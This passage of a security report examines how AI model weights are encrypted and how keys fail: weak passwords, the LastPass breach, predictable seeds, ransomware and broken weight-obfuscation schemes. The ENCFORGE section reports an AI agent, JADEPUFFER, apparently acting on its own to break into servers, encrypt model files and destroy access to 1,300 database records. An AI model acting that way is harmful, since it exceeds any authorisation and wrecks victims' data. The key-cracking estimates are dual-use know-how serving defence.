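|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SHA-256 | One hash | Negligible | Not recommended |
| PBKDF2 with SHA-256 | A long chain of hashes | Negligible | 600,000 iterations |
| scrypt | Filling a table and rereading it | 128 MiB | N = 2¹⁷, r = 8, p = 1 |
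| Argon2id | Repeated passes over a table | 19 MiB | 2 iterations, parallelism 1 |

The Argon2id row shows one of five settings that OWASP treats as equally strong, according to *The complete guide to password hashing*. The guide recommends Argon2id for new software and PBKDF2 only for systems that must meet FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptography.

NIST's 2010 recommendation on deriving keys from passwords for storage approves only PBKDF2. It requires a random salt of at least 128 bits and at least 1,000 iterations, which add just 10 bits to the difficulty of guessing the password. It recommends setting the iteration count as high as users can tolerate, and suggests 10 million for especially critical keys. The 1,000-iteration minimum is now too low, since one graphics card could search for an eight-letter password at that setting in under six hours.

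Argon2id's memory use limits an RTX 4090 graphics card to about 13,000 password guesses a second. The card's memory can move about a terabyte a second, and each guess moves roughly 80 MB, because it writes 19 MiB twice and reads at least as much. The card also has more than 16,000 processors, but its 24 GB of memory has room for only about 1,300 simultaneous guesses at 19 MiB each. PBKDF2 at 600,000 iterations limits the card to a similar rate, but Argon2id makes the owner wait much less and reduces what an attacker would gain from special chips.

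OWASP's figures are a compromise for websites, which may have to check many logins every second, whereas software that loads an encrypted model derives the key once, before a load that may take minutes. The documentation of libsodium, a widely used cryptography library, suggests at most one second for online logins and up to five for desktop programs. It allows even slower settings for infrequent jobs such as restoring an encrypted backup, and loading a large model is more like those jobs. It still calls strong passwords the best defence against guessing.

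### The stolen LastPass vaults

In 2022, attackers stole a large number of encrypted customer files from the password manager LastPass. These files, called vaults, hold customers' passwords and notes, and each customer opens theirs with one master password. Many customers also kept the secret phrases that control their cryptocurrency in their vaults.

*Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes in detail how intruders copied source code containing an encrypted key to the company's backups. They planted a keylogger on a senior engineer's home computer, captured his master password, and used it to open his vault, which held the key that decrypted the backup key. Between 19 August and 22 September 2022 they copied the backups, including the vaults of 1,216,107 people in the UK. So the intruders got through the outer layer of encryption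 without guessing anything, and only the customers' master passwords still protected the vaults.

LastPass encrypted the vaults with AES-256 and derived each key with PBKDF2, using the customer's username as the salt. The default, which customers could change, was 100,100 iterations in 2022 and is now 600,000. After the theft, the security researcher Wladimir Palant and some customers reported that older accounts had stayed at 5,000 iterations, and a few at 500 or one.

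In December 2022 LastPass told its customers that with the default settings "it would take millions of years to guess your master password". That is true if the password is random, mixes capitals, digits and symbols, and has 12 characters, the minimum length at the time. But a length rule cannot ensure that a password is random, and one graphics card could find a 12-character password in under three hours at 100,100 iterations if it was among the billion most common.

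Using the usernames as salts did help. TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* puts the number of stolen vaults at roughly 30 million. Trying a billion passwords on each would take more than 80 million card-hours and cost about $40 million at 50 cents per card-hour. But LastPass had left the website addresses in the vaults unencrypted, so the thieves could pick out customers of cryptocurrency exchanges and start with their vaults.

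TRM, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, traced more than $35 million that it links to the theft. In late 2024 and early 2025, about $28 million passed through a mixing service, which pools many people's coins to hide their origin. Another $7 million followed in a wave that TRM identified in September 2025. Other estimates cover different periods and may overlap with this one. The investigator ZachXBT attributed $12.38 million in thefts on two days in December 2024 to the breach, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* cites earlier findings from MetaMask, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, that suggest losses of nearly $100 million.

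The claim that the thieves got these coins by cracking vaults is an inference. TRM's evidence consists of transactions, which show that the thieves loaded stolen keys into the same wallet software, moved the money in the same way, and cashed out through the same Russian exchanges. This supports the view that one group committed many of the thefts, but it cannot show how the group got any particular key. Malware or phishing could explain some cases. US prosecutors drew a similar inference in March 2025, when they sought to forfeit about $24 million from a $150 million theft. They said investigators believed the thieves had used data stolen from an online password manager, which the filing did not name.

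The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 for letting staff open work accounts on personal devices and link those accounts to their private ones under one master password. It did not fault the iteration count. It had seen no evidence that anyone had read the contents of a vault, and it left the stolen vaults out when it assessed how serious the failings were, because it concluded that the thieves could not use them.

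That finding is compatible with TRM's. Offline guessing leaves no trace on LastPass's servers, so neither the company nor the regulator was likely to see evidence of it. The ICO's reasoning also fits customers with strong master passwords better, because a thief needs the master password to read a vault but can guess a weak one. Somebody probably cracked a substantial number of vaults, though nobody has published a count.

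LastPass customers could make a cracked vault worth much less by moving their cryptocurrency to new wallets. The owner of a stolen model has no similar way to reduce the value of the stolen file.

### Model tools that accept text as a key

Servers don't need memorable keys, and software can load a random 32-byte key as easily as a password. Developers still protect models with passwords because many tools ask for a string of text.

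*Protecting Core ML Models*, a Fritz AI tutorial for iPhone developers, uses the first 32 bytes of a developer's passphrase directly as an AES-256 key, with no salt and no key derivation function. Thirty-two random printable characters would be strong enough, at about 210 bits of entropy, but a meaningful phrase is much weaker. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, so 32 letters would have roughly 19 to 42 bits, and an attacker would try song lyrics and famous quotations first. A developer whose passphrase is too short for the code might well repeat it or pad it with zeros, which adds no entropy.

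For iPhones running systems older than iOS 13, the tutorial uses the RNCryptor library, which does add a salt and runs 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2. This makes the same passphrase about 13 bits harder to guess than it is with the method used for newer systems.

Other tools handle text better. docs.rs' *pacha/crypto.rs* documents a Rust library for encrypting model files that derives the key from a text password with Argon2id. Its sample code uses a short, readable phrase as the password. Developers tend to copy samples, and Argon2id cannot protect those who copy the phrase along with the code.

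Tensorizer, a tool from the cloud company CoreWeave for loading models quickly, can generate a random key, which is the recommended option, or derive one from text with Argon2id. The example commands use libsodium's "moderate" settings, 256 MiB of memory and three iterations. By the earlier estimate, an RTX 4090 could test at most about 630 passwords a second at these settings. One card would need more than ten years to try every eight-letter password, but 2,400 cards would finish in under two days, at a cost of about $47,000. Eight random letters are therefore too weak to protect a valuable model, even with a good key derivation function.

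CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* page describes the encryption as a modified form of XSalsa20-Poly1305, an authenticated cipher with a 256-bit key. The tool encrypts each chunk of the weights separately, and does not encrypt or authenticate the tensors' names, types or shapes. A thief can therefore see what kind of model a file holds before trying to guess the key, much as the LastPass thieves could read the website addresses. The page also warns that the encryption does not protect against someone reordering the chunks or cutting some off.

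The weakest keys appear in discussions of NVIDIA's TAO Toolkit, a set of tools for adapting pretrained models, mostly for computer vision. Until version 5.0, developers gave the toolkit a key when training a model, and it exported the result as an encrypted .etlt file. They had to enter the key again in a separate converter, since retired, to prepare the file for use. NVIDIA's page for the converter lists the key as a command-line option, so the key can easily end up in a saved command history.

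The toolkit did not require a strong key. In *Tao-converter [ERROR] Failed to parse the model*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that training worked with a three-character key. There are about 830,000 strings of three printable characters, so someone testing only 10,000 a second would try them all in 83 seconds. At least one other developer used the access key for an NVIDIA account as the encryption key. Such a key is presumably long and random, but anyone given it to decrypt the model also gets access to the account.

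NVIDIA also encrypted some of its own pretrained models with a shared key that it gave to users. In another thread, *Retail Object Detection with EfficientDet*, a reply suggests this key to a user whose model would not load, and the user confirms that training could then start. Sharing the key is harmless for a model that NVIDIA wants people to use. But if a developer keeps that key for a model trained on private data, the key's effective strength is about zero bits, because anyone who has read the forum would try it first. No salt or iteration count can raise that strength.

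Since version 5.0, NVIDIA's toolkit has exported models in ONNX, an open model format, and no longer encrypts them, as a reply in *ONNX Output in TAO 5.0* explains. A developer who wants an encrypted file now has to encrypt it separately, which at least gives them an occasion to think about the key.

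## Keys made by predictable random number generators

A developer who distrusts passwords can have a program generate a random 32-byte key instead. Most programs get random numbers from a calculation, and an attacker who can repeat the calculation gets the same key. The number of keys the attacker has to try then depends on how many starting values the calculation could have used.

### Seeds and generators

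A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same stream. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) point out in *When Private Keys are Public* that anyone who knows all the inputs to any such generator and the order of the calls can predict its output.

Suppose a program seeds its generator with a 32-bit number and uses the first 256 bits of the stream as an AES key. AES accepts any of 2²⁵⁶ keys, but the program can produce at most one key per seed, or about 4.3 billion (2³²) in total, whatever the key length. Calculating a key from its seed may take longer than testing the key, but a desktop processor can still try a million seeds a second and finish all of them in about 72 minutes.

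A generator's large internal state can make it easy to overlook how small its seed is. The Mersenne Twister, a popular generator for simulations, has 19,937 bits of internal state, but programs commonly fill all of it from a 32-bit seed. Zellic, a security firm, describes a similar problem in Dart, a programming language for mobile apps. The software cut the seed of Dart's ordinary generator to 32 bits, although developers might expect 64 bits of security from its 64-bit state.

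A cryptographically secure generator must meet a stricter condition, which is that someone who sees any amount of its output cannot work out the rest with a practical amount of computation. The Mersenne Twister fails this even with a good seed, because 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs are enough to calculate its whole state. Secure generators use a cipher or a hash function to meet the condition, but their security also depends on nobody being able to guess the seed. With a 32-bit seed, a secure generator still produces at most 2³² keys.

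Machine-learning code is at particular risk because researchers deliberately fix the seeds of ordinary random number generators, often at 42, so that they can repeat an experiment exactly. If the same script then draws an encryption key from that generator, anyone who has the script can calculate the key.

### The clock as a seed

Programmers often seed a generator with the current time, since it differs on every run. An attacker can often learn the second in which a program made a key from a log entry or a file's date. Even if the clock counts nanoseconds, that leaves only a billion possible seeds, about 2³⁰.

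The table shows how many candidates remain when the searcher knows less than that. The times are for trying them all on one RTX 4090 at 27 billion AES keys a second, and exclude the time needed to calculate each key from its seed.

| What the searcher knows about the time | Candidates | Bits | One card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second | 10⁹ | 30 | 0.04 seconds |
| The day | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 46 | 53 minutes |
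| The year | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 55 | 14 days |
| Only that it was between 1970 and 2026 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 2 years |

Most computer clocks count from 1970, so the last row covers nearly every time a clock could have given. A cluster of 2,400 cards would search even that range in under eight hours.

Random-looking passwords can have the same flaw. Until 2015, the password manager RoboForm generated them from the device's clock. Willison (2024) describes how someone used this to greatly shorten the list of possible passwords and recover a lost cryptocurrency wallet with the owner's consent.

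### Debian's 294,912 keys

The best-known failure of a random number generator affected Debian, a version of Linux that many servers use, and systems based on it such as Ubuntu. A testing tool had warned that OpenSSL, Debian's main cryptography library, was reading memory before anything had written to it. Debian's developers changed the code to stop the warning. Yilek and colleagues explain that the change also stopped OpenSSL from mixing unpredictable data into its generator. The altered code still mixed in the length of each piece of data, which an attacker could predict.

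The main input that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program, which had 32,768 possible values. The result also depended on the type of processor and on how OpenSSL handled a file of saved random data, each with three possibilities. Together, these gave 294,912 possible keys of each length, or about 18 bits. Most of the affected keys were RSA keys, which take longer to generate than AES keys, but an attacker could still generate them all in hours to days and then look up any server's key in the list.

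In the official warning of 13 May 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) dates the first faulty version to 17 September 2006. Weimer urged users to recreate every key they had generated with OpenSSL on the affected systems, because correcting the generator does not make existing keys harder to guess.

Many administrators were slow to do so. Yilek and colleagues surveyed more than 50,000 web servers and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had weak keys at the start still had them. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 survey that found the keys on 31,111 servers that accept remote logins, 0.34% of those it examined. Hanno Böck's *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (secvuln.info, 2024) reports them in 855 of 355,055 records that mail systems use to check signatures on emails. Most of these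 records contained the same key, so the number of separate mistakes was much smaller.

Researchers could count these weak keys because servers publish the matching public keys. They can't count weak keys for encrypted model files this way, because the files don't reveal comparable information. If a developer had made an AES-256 key with a short OpenSSL command on an affected machine, the list of possible keys would have been about as short as the RSA list. One graphics card could test 294,912 AES keys in 11 microseconds.

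### Wallets with 32-bit seeds

In July 2023 a cryptocurrency owner found a wallet empty. According to Milk Sad, a group of researchers who investigated the theft, the owner had generated the wallet's key as a 24-word phrase on a laptop with no network connection. The phrase encodes 256 bits, and the owner entered it only into dedicated hardware devices. But the program that generated it, Libbitcoin Explorer, seeded the Mersenne Twister with 32 bits of the system time. NIST's *CVE-2023-39910 Detail* confirms that versions 3.0.0 to 3.6.0 limited the entropy to 32 bits regardless of the user's settings.

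The researchers also found about 2,600 weak wallets that seemed to share one owner. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) raises that number to more than 227,200. The group had missed most of them because it checked only the first key from each seed, whereas the wallets' software often took 18 keys in a row from one stream, and sometimes more than 100. Taking later keys from a stream adds little protection, because checking 102 positions for every seed adds less than seven bits to the search, for a total of about 2³⁹ keys.

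Unknown people had emptied these wallets by January 2025. The update's author suspects theft but calls this an unconfirmed theory, because the owner might have moved the coins.

A much larger loss may have a similar cause. Finance Magnates reports that, according to the analysis firm Arkham, the Bitcoin mining pool LuBian lost 127,426 bitcoin in 2020, then worth about $3.5 billion. Safeheron, a company that sells wallet security, says researchers have found a potential connection between LuBian and wallets with weak seeds. The connection is an inference, and settling it would require LuBian's key-generation software or someone who knew it.

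### Akira

A predictable generator can also help the rightful owner of encrypted files when a criminal made the key. Akira is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand money for the key. In *Decrypting Encrypted files from Akira Ransomware* (2025), a programmer describes recovering a company's files without paying.

This version of Akira used a cryptographically secure generator, but weakened it by seeding it with the time in nanoseconds. For each file, it read the clock four times to make a key and a starting value for each of two ciphers. It stored these values at the end of the file under 4,096-bit RSA encryption, which the programmer could not break.

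Logs and file dates narrowed the time to within seconds. The programmer had to find two of the clock readings together, and a single second contains about 500 quadrillion possible pairs. In tests on the company's hardware, the second reading usually came two to four million nanoseconds after the first. With some allowance for variation, that left about 4.5 quadrillion pairs, or 2⁵². The 128-bit key and its 128-bit starting value therefore had a combined effective strength of only 52 bits.

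Akira's generator also applied SHA-256 about 1,500 times to each reading, much as a password-based key derivation function would. This hardly slowed the search, because each second contained only a billion possible readings. A graphics card converted a second's worth in under six minutes, and the programmer could then reuse the results in every pair. A slow step protects a combination of secrets properly only if it processes them together.

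Searching one second of clock time cost $261 on rented RTX 4090 cards. The programmer warns that a victim with many files might have to search ten seconds or more. This recovery cost about $1,200 in total, including failed experiments, and took almost three weeks. The ransomware's makers have since released a version that resists the method, but it works as well as before on files that the old version encrypted.

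### ENCFORGE

The programmer who beat the Akira ransomware guesses that about 99.9% of ransomware victims cannot recover their files without the key. They may well include the victims of ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that targets AI models. The security company Sysdig reported it on 20 July 2026. ENCFORGE encrypts about 180 file types, including training data, safetensors and the other main formats for model weights, according to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026).

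Sysdig attributes ENCFORGE to JADEPUFFER, its name for an attacker that it believes is an AI agent working largely on its own. The attacker got in through Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models. Versions of Langflow before 1.3.0 let any remote attacker run code on the server (The Hacker News, 2026).

ENCFORGE encrypts files with AES-256 in counter mode, then encrypts the AES key with a 2,048-bit RSA public key built into the program. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the AES key, so the victim can't learn how to recover the files by studying the program. NIST rates RSA keys of this length at 112 bits of security, which is far beyond any practical search.

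A victim's remaining hope would be a mistake like Akira's. Clark does not identify the generator that makes the AES keys, so it could be weak. This is not very likely, because ENCFORGE's makers used version 1.22 of the programming language Go, in which even the ordinary generator takes its seed from the operating system unless the programmer sets one.

If the program uses one AES key for a whole run and repeats its counter values, the victim could also use an unencrypted copy of one file to help recover others. Clark's text describes one key for each run, but a table in the same report describes one for each file. Clark does not report repeated counter values or mention a free decryption tool.

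Without a way to recover the key, a victim who won't pay has to restore a backup or train the model again. Clark estimates that retraining costs $75,000 to $500,000 per model, and the victim must first reconstruct the training data if ENCFORGE encrypted that too. Paying might not work either. According to ManageEngine, the agent in JADEPUFFER's first campaign encrypted more than 1,300 database records with a key that it displayed once and never stored, so nobody could have sold the victim the key.

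Strong encryption keeps out anyone without the key, including the file's owner. A company that encrypts its only copy of a model and then loses the key is locked out of it, as ENCFORGE's victims are locked out of their files, so keys need backups.

### Why statistical tests miss a weak seed

Debian's flaw lasted 20 months in a library that people used all over the world. Nobody reported it sooner, even though statisticians have developed many tests of randomness and the generator had only a few hundred thousand possible outputs. At least one person came across the flaw nearly a year before the announcement but did not report it, as *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) recounts.

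Tests of randomness look for patterns within a stream of numbers, such as too many ones or a repeating sequence. A stream generated from a small seed can lack such patterns. For example, if a program hashes the number 7 with SHA-256, the 256-bit output looks random, and the program can extend it into a long stream by hashing 7 together with a counter. A test that could tell this stream from random numbers without trying seeds would expose a serious weakness in SHA-256. But anyone who suspects that the seed is a small whole number will try 7 almost immediately. Speakers on a podcast by Sectigo, a company that issues certificates for websites, made the same point about Debian, saying that any single key "would look fine".

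Comparing many keys is more effective, because a generator with few possible outputs soon repeats one. If all 32,768 process IDs were equally likely, a tester on one type of machine would have a 50% chance of seeing a repeat after about 213 keys. With 32-bit seeds it would take about 77,000 keys, far more than most companies generate for their models. A generator seeded from a clock in nanoseconds might never repeat a key, because each seed is a later time than the one before. To find the flaw, somebody has to read the code and trace where the seed comes from.

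### Getting an unpredictable seed

Developers can avoid most of these failures by generating the key with the operating system's secure random number generator. Linux, Windows and macOS seed this generator with measurements that outsiders cannot predict, such as the exact times at which devices interrupt the processor. In Python, the `secrets` module uses the system's generator, while the `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for handling keys, can instead generate the key from its own physical noise source.

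NIST's SP 800-90 series sets standards for random number generation in three parts. SP 800-90A specifies secure generators built from hash functions or AES, SP 800-90B covers the noise sources that seed them, and SP 800-90C explains how to combine the two. SP 800-90B measures the quality of a noise source by its min-entropy. Its statistical tests are useful because they examine the raw noise, before hashing can disguise flaws. It also requires data from 1,000 restarts, which can reveal a source that begins almost the same way each time.

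SP 800-90A originally included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designers could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator after press reports in 2013 suggested that the NSA had kept such a secret. The remaining generators do not have the structure that made this possible.

Even a good system generator needs time to collect unpredictable events, so a key made just after a machine starts may be weak. On Linux, the `getrandom` function waits by default until the generator is ready, but reads from the older `/dev/urandom` file traditionally did not wait. Yilek and colleagues doubted that early keys were a common problem. The process IDs behind the weak Debian keys were only slightly biased towards low numbers, which suggests that administrators had usually generated keys well after startup. This is less reassuring today, because cloud software often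 sets up a server automatically and may generate its keys within seconds of first boot.

Cloning a virtual machine, a simulated computer that an operator can copy while it runs, causes a related problem. The copy includes the generator's internal state, so two clones may produce the same numbers until each has collected new events. If they encrypt different models in that time, they could repeat both the key and the nonce, and an attacker would not need to search for the key. Some cloud systems now notify a virtual machine that it is a clone, and recent versions of Linux respond by reseeding the generator. A program that keeps its own generator in memory may still use the old state. Generating keys in a hardware module or on one long-running machine is safer than generating them on each clone.

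## Encryption schemes designed for model weights

If a company encrypts a model with AES and a key from a good random number generator, a thief can't practically guess the key. Some researchers nevertheless propose using a secret to alter the weights themselves, instead of encrypting the file with a standard cipher. Many of these schemes have far more possible keys than AES, but attackers have broken several of them without searching for the key.

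### Why researchers change the weights

Speed is no longer a strong argument for such schemes, though it is a common one. A graphics card that tests 27 billion AES keys a second can decrypt at least 400 GB a second, so it could decrypt the 812 GB Llama file in about two seconds. Reading the file from disk takes far longer. Loading part of a model doesn't require a special scheme either, because counter mode allows any block to be decrypted separately.

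The case for these schemes is stronger when the model runs on a customer's phone or computer. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary encryption leaves a complete decrypted copy in the device's memory when the model runs. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, can hide the weights from the device's owner but is usually slow. Many schemes therefore disguise the weights, let an ordinary graphics processor do the heavy multiplication with them, and correct the results inside the protected part. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 1.49 times for one such scheme, compared with 112 times for running the whole model in protected hardware.

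Changing the weights can also produce a model that runs but performs badly without the key. The file keeps its normal format, so a seller can give the same file to everybody and the key only to paying customers.

### Transforming every weight

*Deep-Lock* (2020) presents a scheme for stopping unauthorised use of a model. It expands one master key into a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ, using AES's key schedule, the procedure by which AES makes the keys for its successive rounds. The encrypted weight is

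cᵢ = S(wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ)

where ⊕ is XOR and S is AES's substitution box, a fixed table that replaces each byte with another. An authorised user looks up the bytes in reverse and applies the XOR again. The method works on any trained network without retraining, and a seller can issue each customer a different key.

In tests on small image classifiers, a wrong key reduced accuracy to chance. The right key restored it, but decryption more than doubled prediction time. The designers also tried to repair a locked model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 10% of the original data. They reported no progress, but did not describe the test in enough detail for others to check it.

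Deep-Lock uses parts of AES but lacks its strength. The substitution table is public, so anyone can undo that step, which leaves a single XOR between a weight and its key. AES's key schedule is also reversible, so one complete round key is enough to calculate a 128-bit master key. This does no harm in AES itself, because at least ten rounds of scrambling hide the round keys, and knowing part of a file encrypted in AES's counter mode does not reveal the key. In Deep-Lock, somebody who already knew a few weights exactly could calculate their keys, and probably the master key too. A thief might know such weights if the company had adapted a public model and left some layers unchanged. This attack is an inference from the design, not a reported one.

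### Reordering and scaling channels

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes a list of numbers to the next layer, one number for each channel. Two successive layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ calculate

W₂ f(W₁x)

where x is the input and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ reorders the list. If the owner reorders the columns of W₂ to match, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. To lock the model, the owner reorders only one of the two matrices and keeps the order as the key. Without it, the numbers reach the wrong channels and the output is useless. The owner can also multiply each channel by a secret number, which an authorised user later divides out.

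Scaling and reordering both take little computation to undo. If a matrix has 768 rows and columns, multiplying by it takes 768 multiplications for each number in the output, whereas undoing the scaling takes one division and undoing the reordering takes no arithmetic. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published schemes for disguising weights on customers' devices and found that nearly all relied mainly on these two operations. The exception, GroupCover, mixes the channels, which hides more but requires much more computation in the protected hardware.

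### Hiding only some of the weights

Another approach encrypts only the most important weights and leaves most of the model readable. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) proposes encrypting the weights with large absolute values. It cites pruning research showing that a network can regain its accuracy through retraining after its small weights are removed. The small weights are therefore less important, but this also shows that retraining can make up for missing weights. Removing large weights does more damage, so a thief would have more to repair. Wang and colleagues cite a later study, TEESlice, which found weaknesses in designs that leave supposedly unimportant weights unprotected.

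LoREnc, from May 2026, removes patterns instead of individual weights. Any matrix W is a sum of simple patterns,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and the sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on decrease. This is the singular value decomposition. LoREnc normally subtracts the four largest patterns from each protected matrix and distributes what is left.

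LoREnc adds the missing patterns to an adapter, a small add-on that fits the model to a particular task. It decomposes the combination again and removes the four largest patterns, which become the key and stay in protected hardware. It then applies a random rotation to the rest so that the stored adapter looks ordinary. Adding the key, the stored adapter and the reduced matrix together gives the original model with its adapter, apart from rounding errors.

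Ahn and colleagues tested this mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. Without the key, its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, fell from 0.267 to 0.118 on a set of 100 captions. Language models also failed without the key. Their perplexity, which rises as they get worse at predicting text, went up by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3. Authorised users got the original performance back, and running the middle block of the image model on a phone took only 0.22% longer.

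The researchers then fine-tuned the locked image model, as a thief might. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a version protected by NNSplitter, an earlier scheme, which had altered 2,295 individual weights. The table gives the CLIP scores after one pass through the data.

| Training examples | NNSplitter | LoREnc, 4 patterns removed | LoREnc, 64 patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.132 |
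| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 | 0.169 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.187 |

LoREnc resists fine-tuning better than NNSplitter, which lost all its effect after 1,000 examples. Ahn and colleagues describe LoREnc's score after 100,000 examples as far below the original, but by then the model had regained about three quarters of what it had lost. The gap may be even smaller, since the same training brought the NNSplitter model down to 0.251. A thief could also train for more than one pass. Removing 64 patterns protects the model better but made the phone test 28% slower.

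The number of patterns removed also has to suit the model. Removing four from Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, left dogs and aeroplanes recognisable, and only removing 16 made them disappear.

Ahn and colleagues claim only "practical empirical resistance" to fine-tuning and similar methods of recovering weights, not cryptographic security, and they exclude leaked keys and physical attacks. Their test models are all public, so anyone could download the originals and calculate the missing patterns. LoREnc therefore makes sense only for a model that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Even then, if the model was derived from a public one, its largest patterns are probably similar to the public model's.

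### The number of keys and security

A large number of possible keys does not by itself make a scheme secure, though designers sometimes argue that it does. People can solve, with pencil and paper, puzzles that replace each letter of the alphabet with another, even though there are 26! possible keys, about 2⁸⁸. A graphics card trying 27 billion keys a second would need around 240 million years on average to find the right one.

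They can do so because English has structure. E is the most common letter, THE is the most common word, and each letter a solver identifies makes the next one easier to find. The unicity distance is about 25 letters, so a single sentence usually has just one sensible solution.

A large number of possible keys protects a message only if a nearly correct key is no more useful than a completely wrong one. A letter-substitution puzzle doesn't meet this condition, because a key with 20 letters right produces mostly readable text. With AES, a key that has 127 of its 128 bits right produces output that looks as random as the output of any other wrong key, so an attacker cannot find the key by improving a guess step by step.

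Reordering channels resembles the letter puzzle. A layer with 4,096 channels has 4,096! possible orders, about 2⁴³²⁵⁰, far more than the 2²⁵⁶ keys of AES-256. But somebody who has a similar model in its original order can identify the channels one at a time. Comparing each of the 4,096 reordered channels with each of the 4,096 known ones takes 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) comparisons, which a graphics card can finish in well under a second.

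A thief can sometimes restore a model without finding the key. NNSplitter altered 2,295 of the image model's roughly 870 million weights, a selection that could be made in about 2⁴⁵⁸⁰⁰ ways. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples restored the model's score without locating any of the altered weights. The resulting weights differed from the originals but worked about as well, which is all that most thieves would want.

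### How a public base model reveals the order

Fine-tuning a public model changes its weights only slightly, because the new model relies on what the old one learned. Each channel's weights form a vector with hundreds of dimensions. Reordering the channels does not change the vectors' directions, and scaling changes only their lengths. A thief who downloads the public model can therefore look for the vector in it that points in almost the same direction as each vector in the protected model.

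A fine-tuned arrow is usually easy to match to its original. Wang and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is zero for arrows that point the same way and one for arrows at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned arrow was 0.0006 from its original and 0.80 from the next closest one. Their attack, ArrowMatch, recovered more than 99% of the hidden order in the models they examined. It then estimated the lengths and fine-tuned the result on less than 1% of the original amount of training data.

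The tests covered five schemes on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. For an image classifier protected only by reordering its weights, the recovered copy was 89.9% accurate, compared with 92.8% for the unprotected weights and 44.1% for an imitation trained only by querying the model. On the largest model, the recovered copy scored 94.95%, the same as the unprotected weights.

Against AES, a public base model helps a thief recognise the right key but not find it.

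Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a replacement. It also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every channel, which changes the channels' directions. ArrowMatch did only about 10% better against it than an imitation model trained by querying the original. The researchers also argued that undoing ArrowCloak would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies several modern encryption methods.

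A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, rejected that argument and broke the scheme. To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors, its designers would have to show that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve the harder problem. They had only rewritten ArrowCloak to resemble it. (Finding the factors of 15 is a factoring problem too, but that does not make it hard.)

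The attack works because every channel contains the same secret vector. Analysing all the channels together reveals this vector, and removing it makes the matches with the public model visible again. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden order without querying the protected model or using any training data. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

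Using more secret vectors makes the model harder to copy. With 512, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the order in one language model, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about what chance would give on that two-way task. However, correcting for 512 vectors in a 768 by 768 matrix takes more arithmetic than the original multiplication, so sending the work to a graphics processor no longer saves anything.

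Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why so many schemes fail in similar ways. They reduced seven of them, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, to four operations on the weights W:

(W + S + L) D Π

S alters a small number of weights, L adds a few shared patterns, D scales the channels and Π reorders them. Even combined, these operations do not completely hide the directions, and an attack on the general form recovered accurate copies.

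Some schemes change their secrets every few rounds but keep the same underlying weights. The device's owner can therefore collect several disguised versions of one model and attack the scheme by comparing them. AES with fresh random keys and nonces does not have this problem.

Zhou and colleagues add two new operations that defeat their own attack. They tested the operations only against that attack, without adapting it to the defence. They say they do not claim universal security, which seems wise given what happened to ArrowCloak.

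### The designers' case and standard encryption

Designers can reply that their schemes are meant to protect weights while a model runs on somebody else's device, when a file encrypted with AES would already be decrypted, and not to replace AES. The schemes may also be enough for licensing, because a customer who would need technical skill and training data to unlock a model may prefer to pay. This deterrent works best against casual copying. Once one person publishes an unlocked copy, others can use it without unlocking the model themselves.

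Wang and colleagues suggest that the less compute-intensive schemes may still be viable for models trained from scratch, where a thief has no public base model for comparison. That is plausible, but ruling out one attack is weaker evidence of security than AES's survival of decades of public attempts to break it. Sun, Bonde and colleagues (2025) note in *Obfuscation for Deep Neural Networks against Model Extraction* that the security of such methods remains difficult to analyse systematically. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe existing schemes with security guarantees as slow and the efficient ones as insecure.

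For a file in storage or in transit, authenticated encryption is better in almost every respect than reordering, scaling or removing weights. It hides all the weights, its security does not depend on whether a similar model is public, and its tag reveals any alteration, a check the other methods do not provide. A company that wants a disguised model on customers' devices can still encrypt the disguised file with AES-GCM until it arrives. The disguise then has to protect the weights only from the people who run the model.

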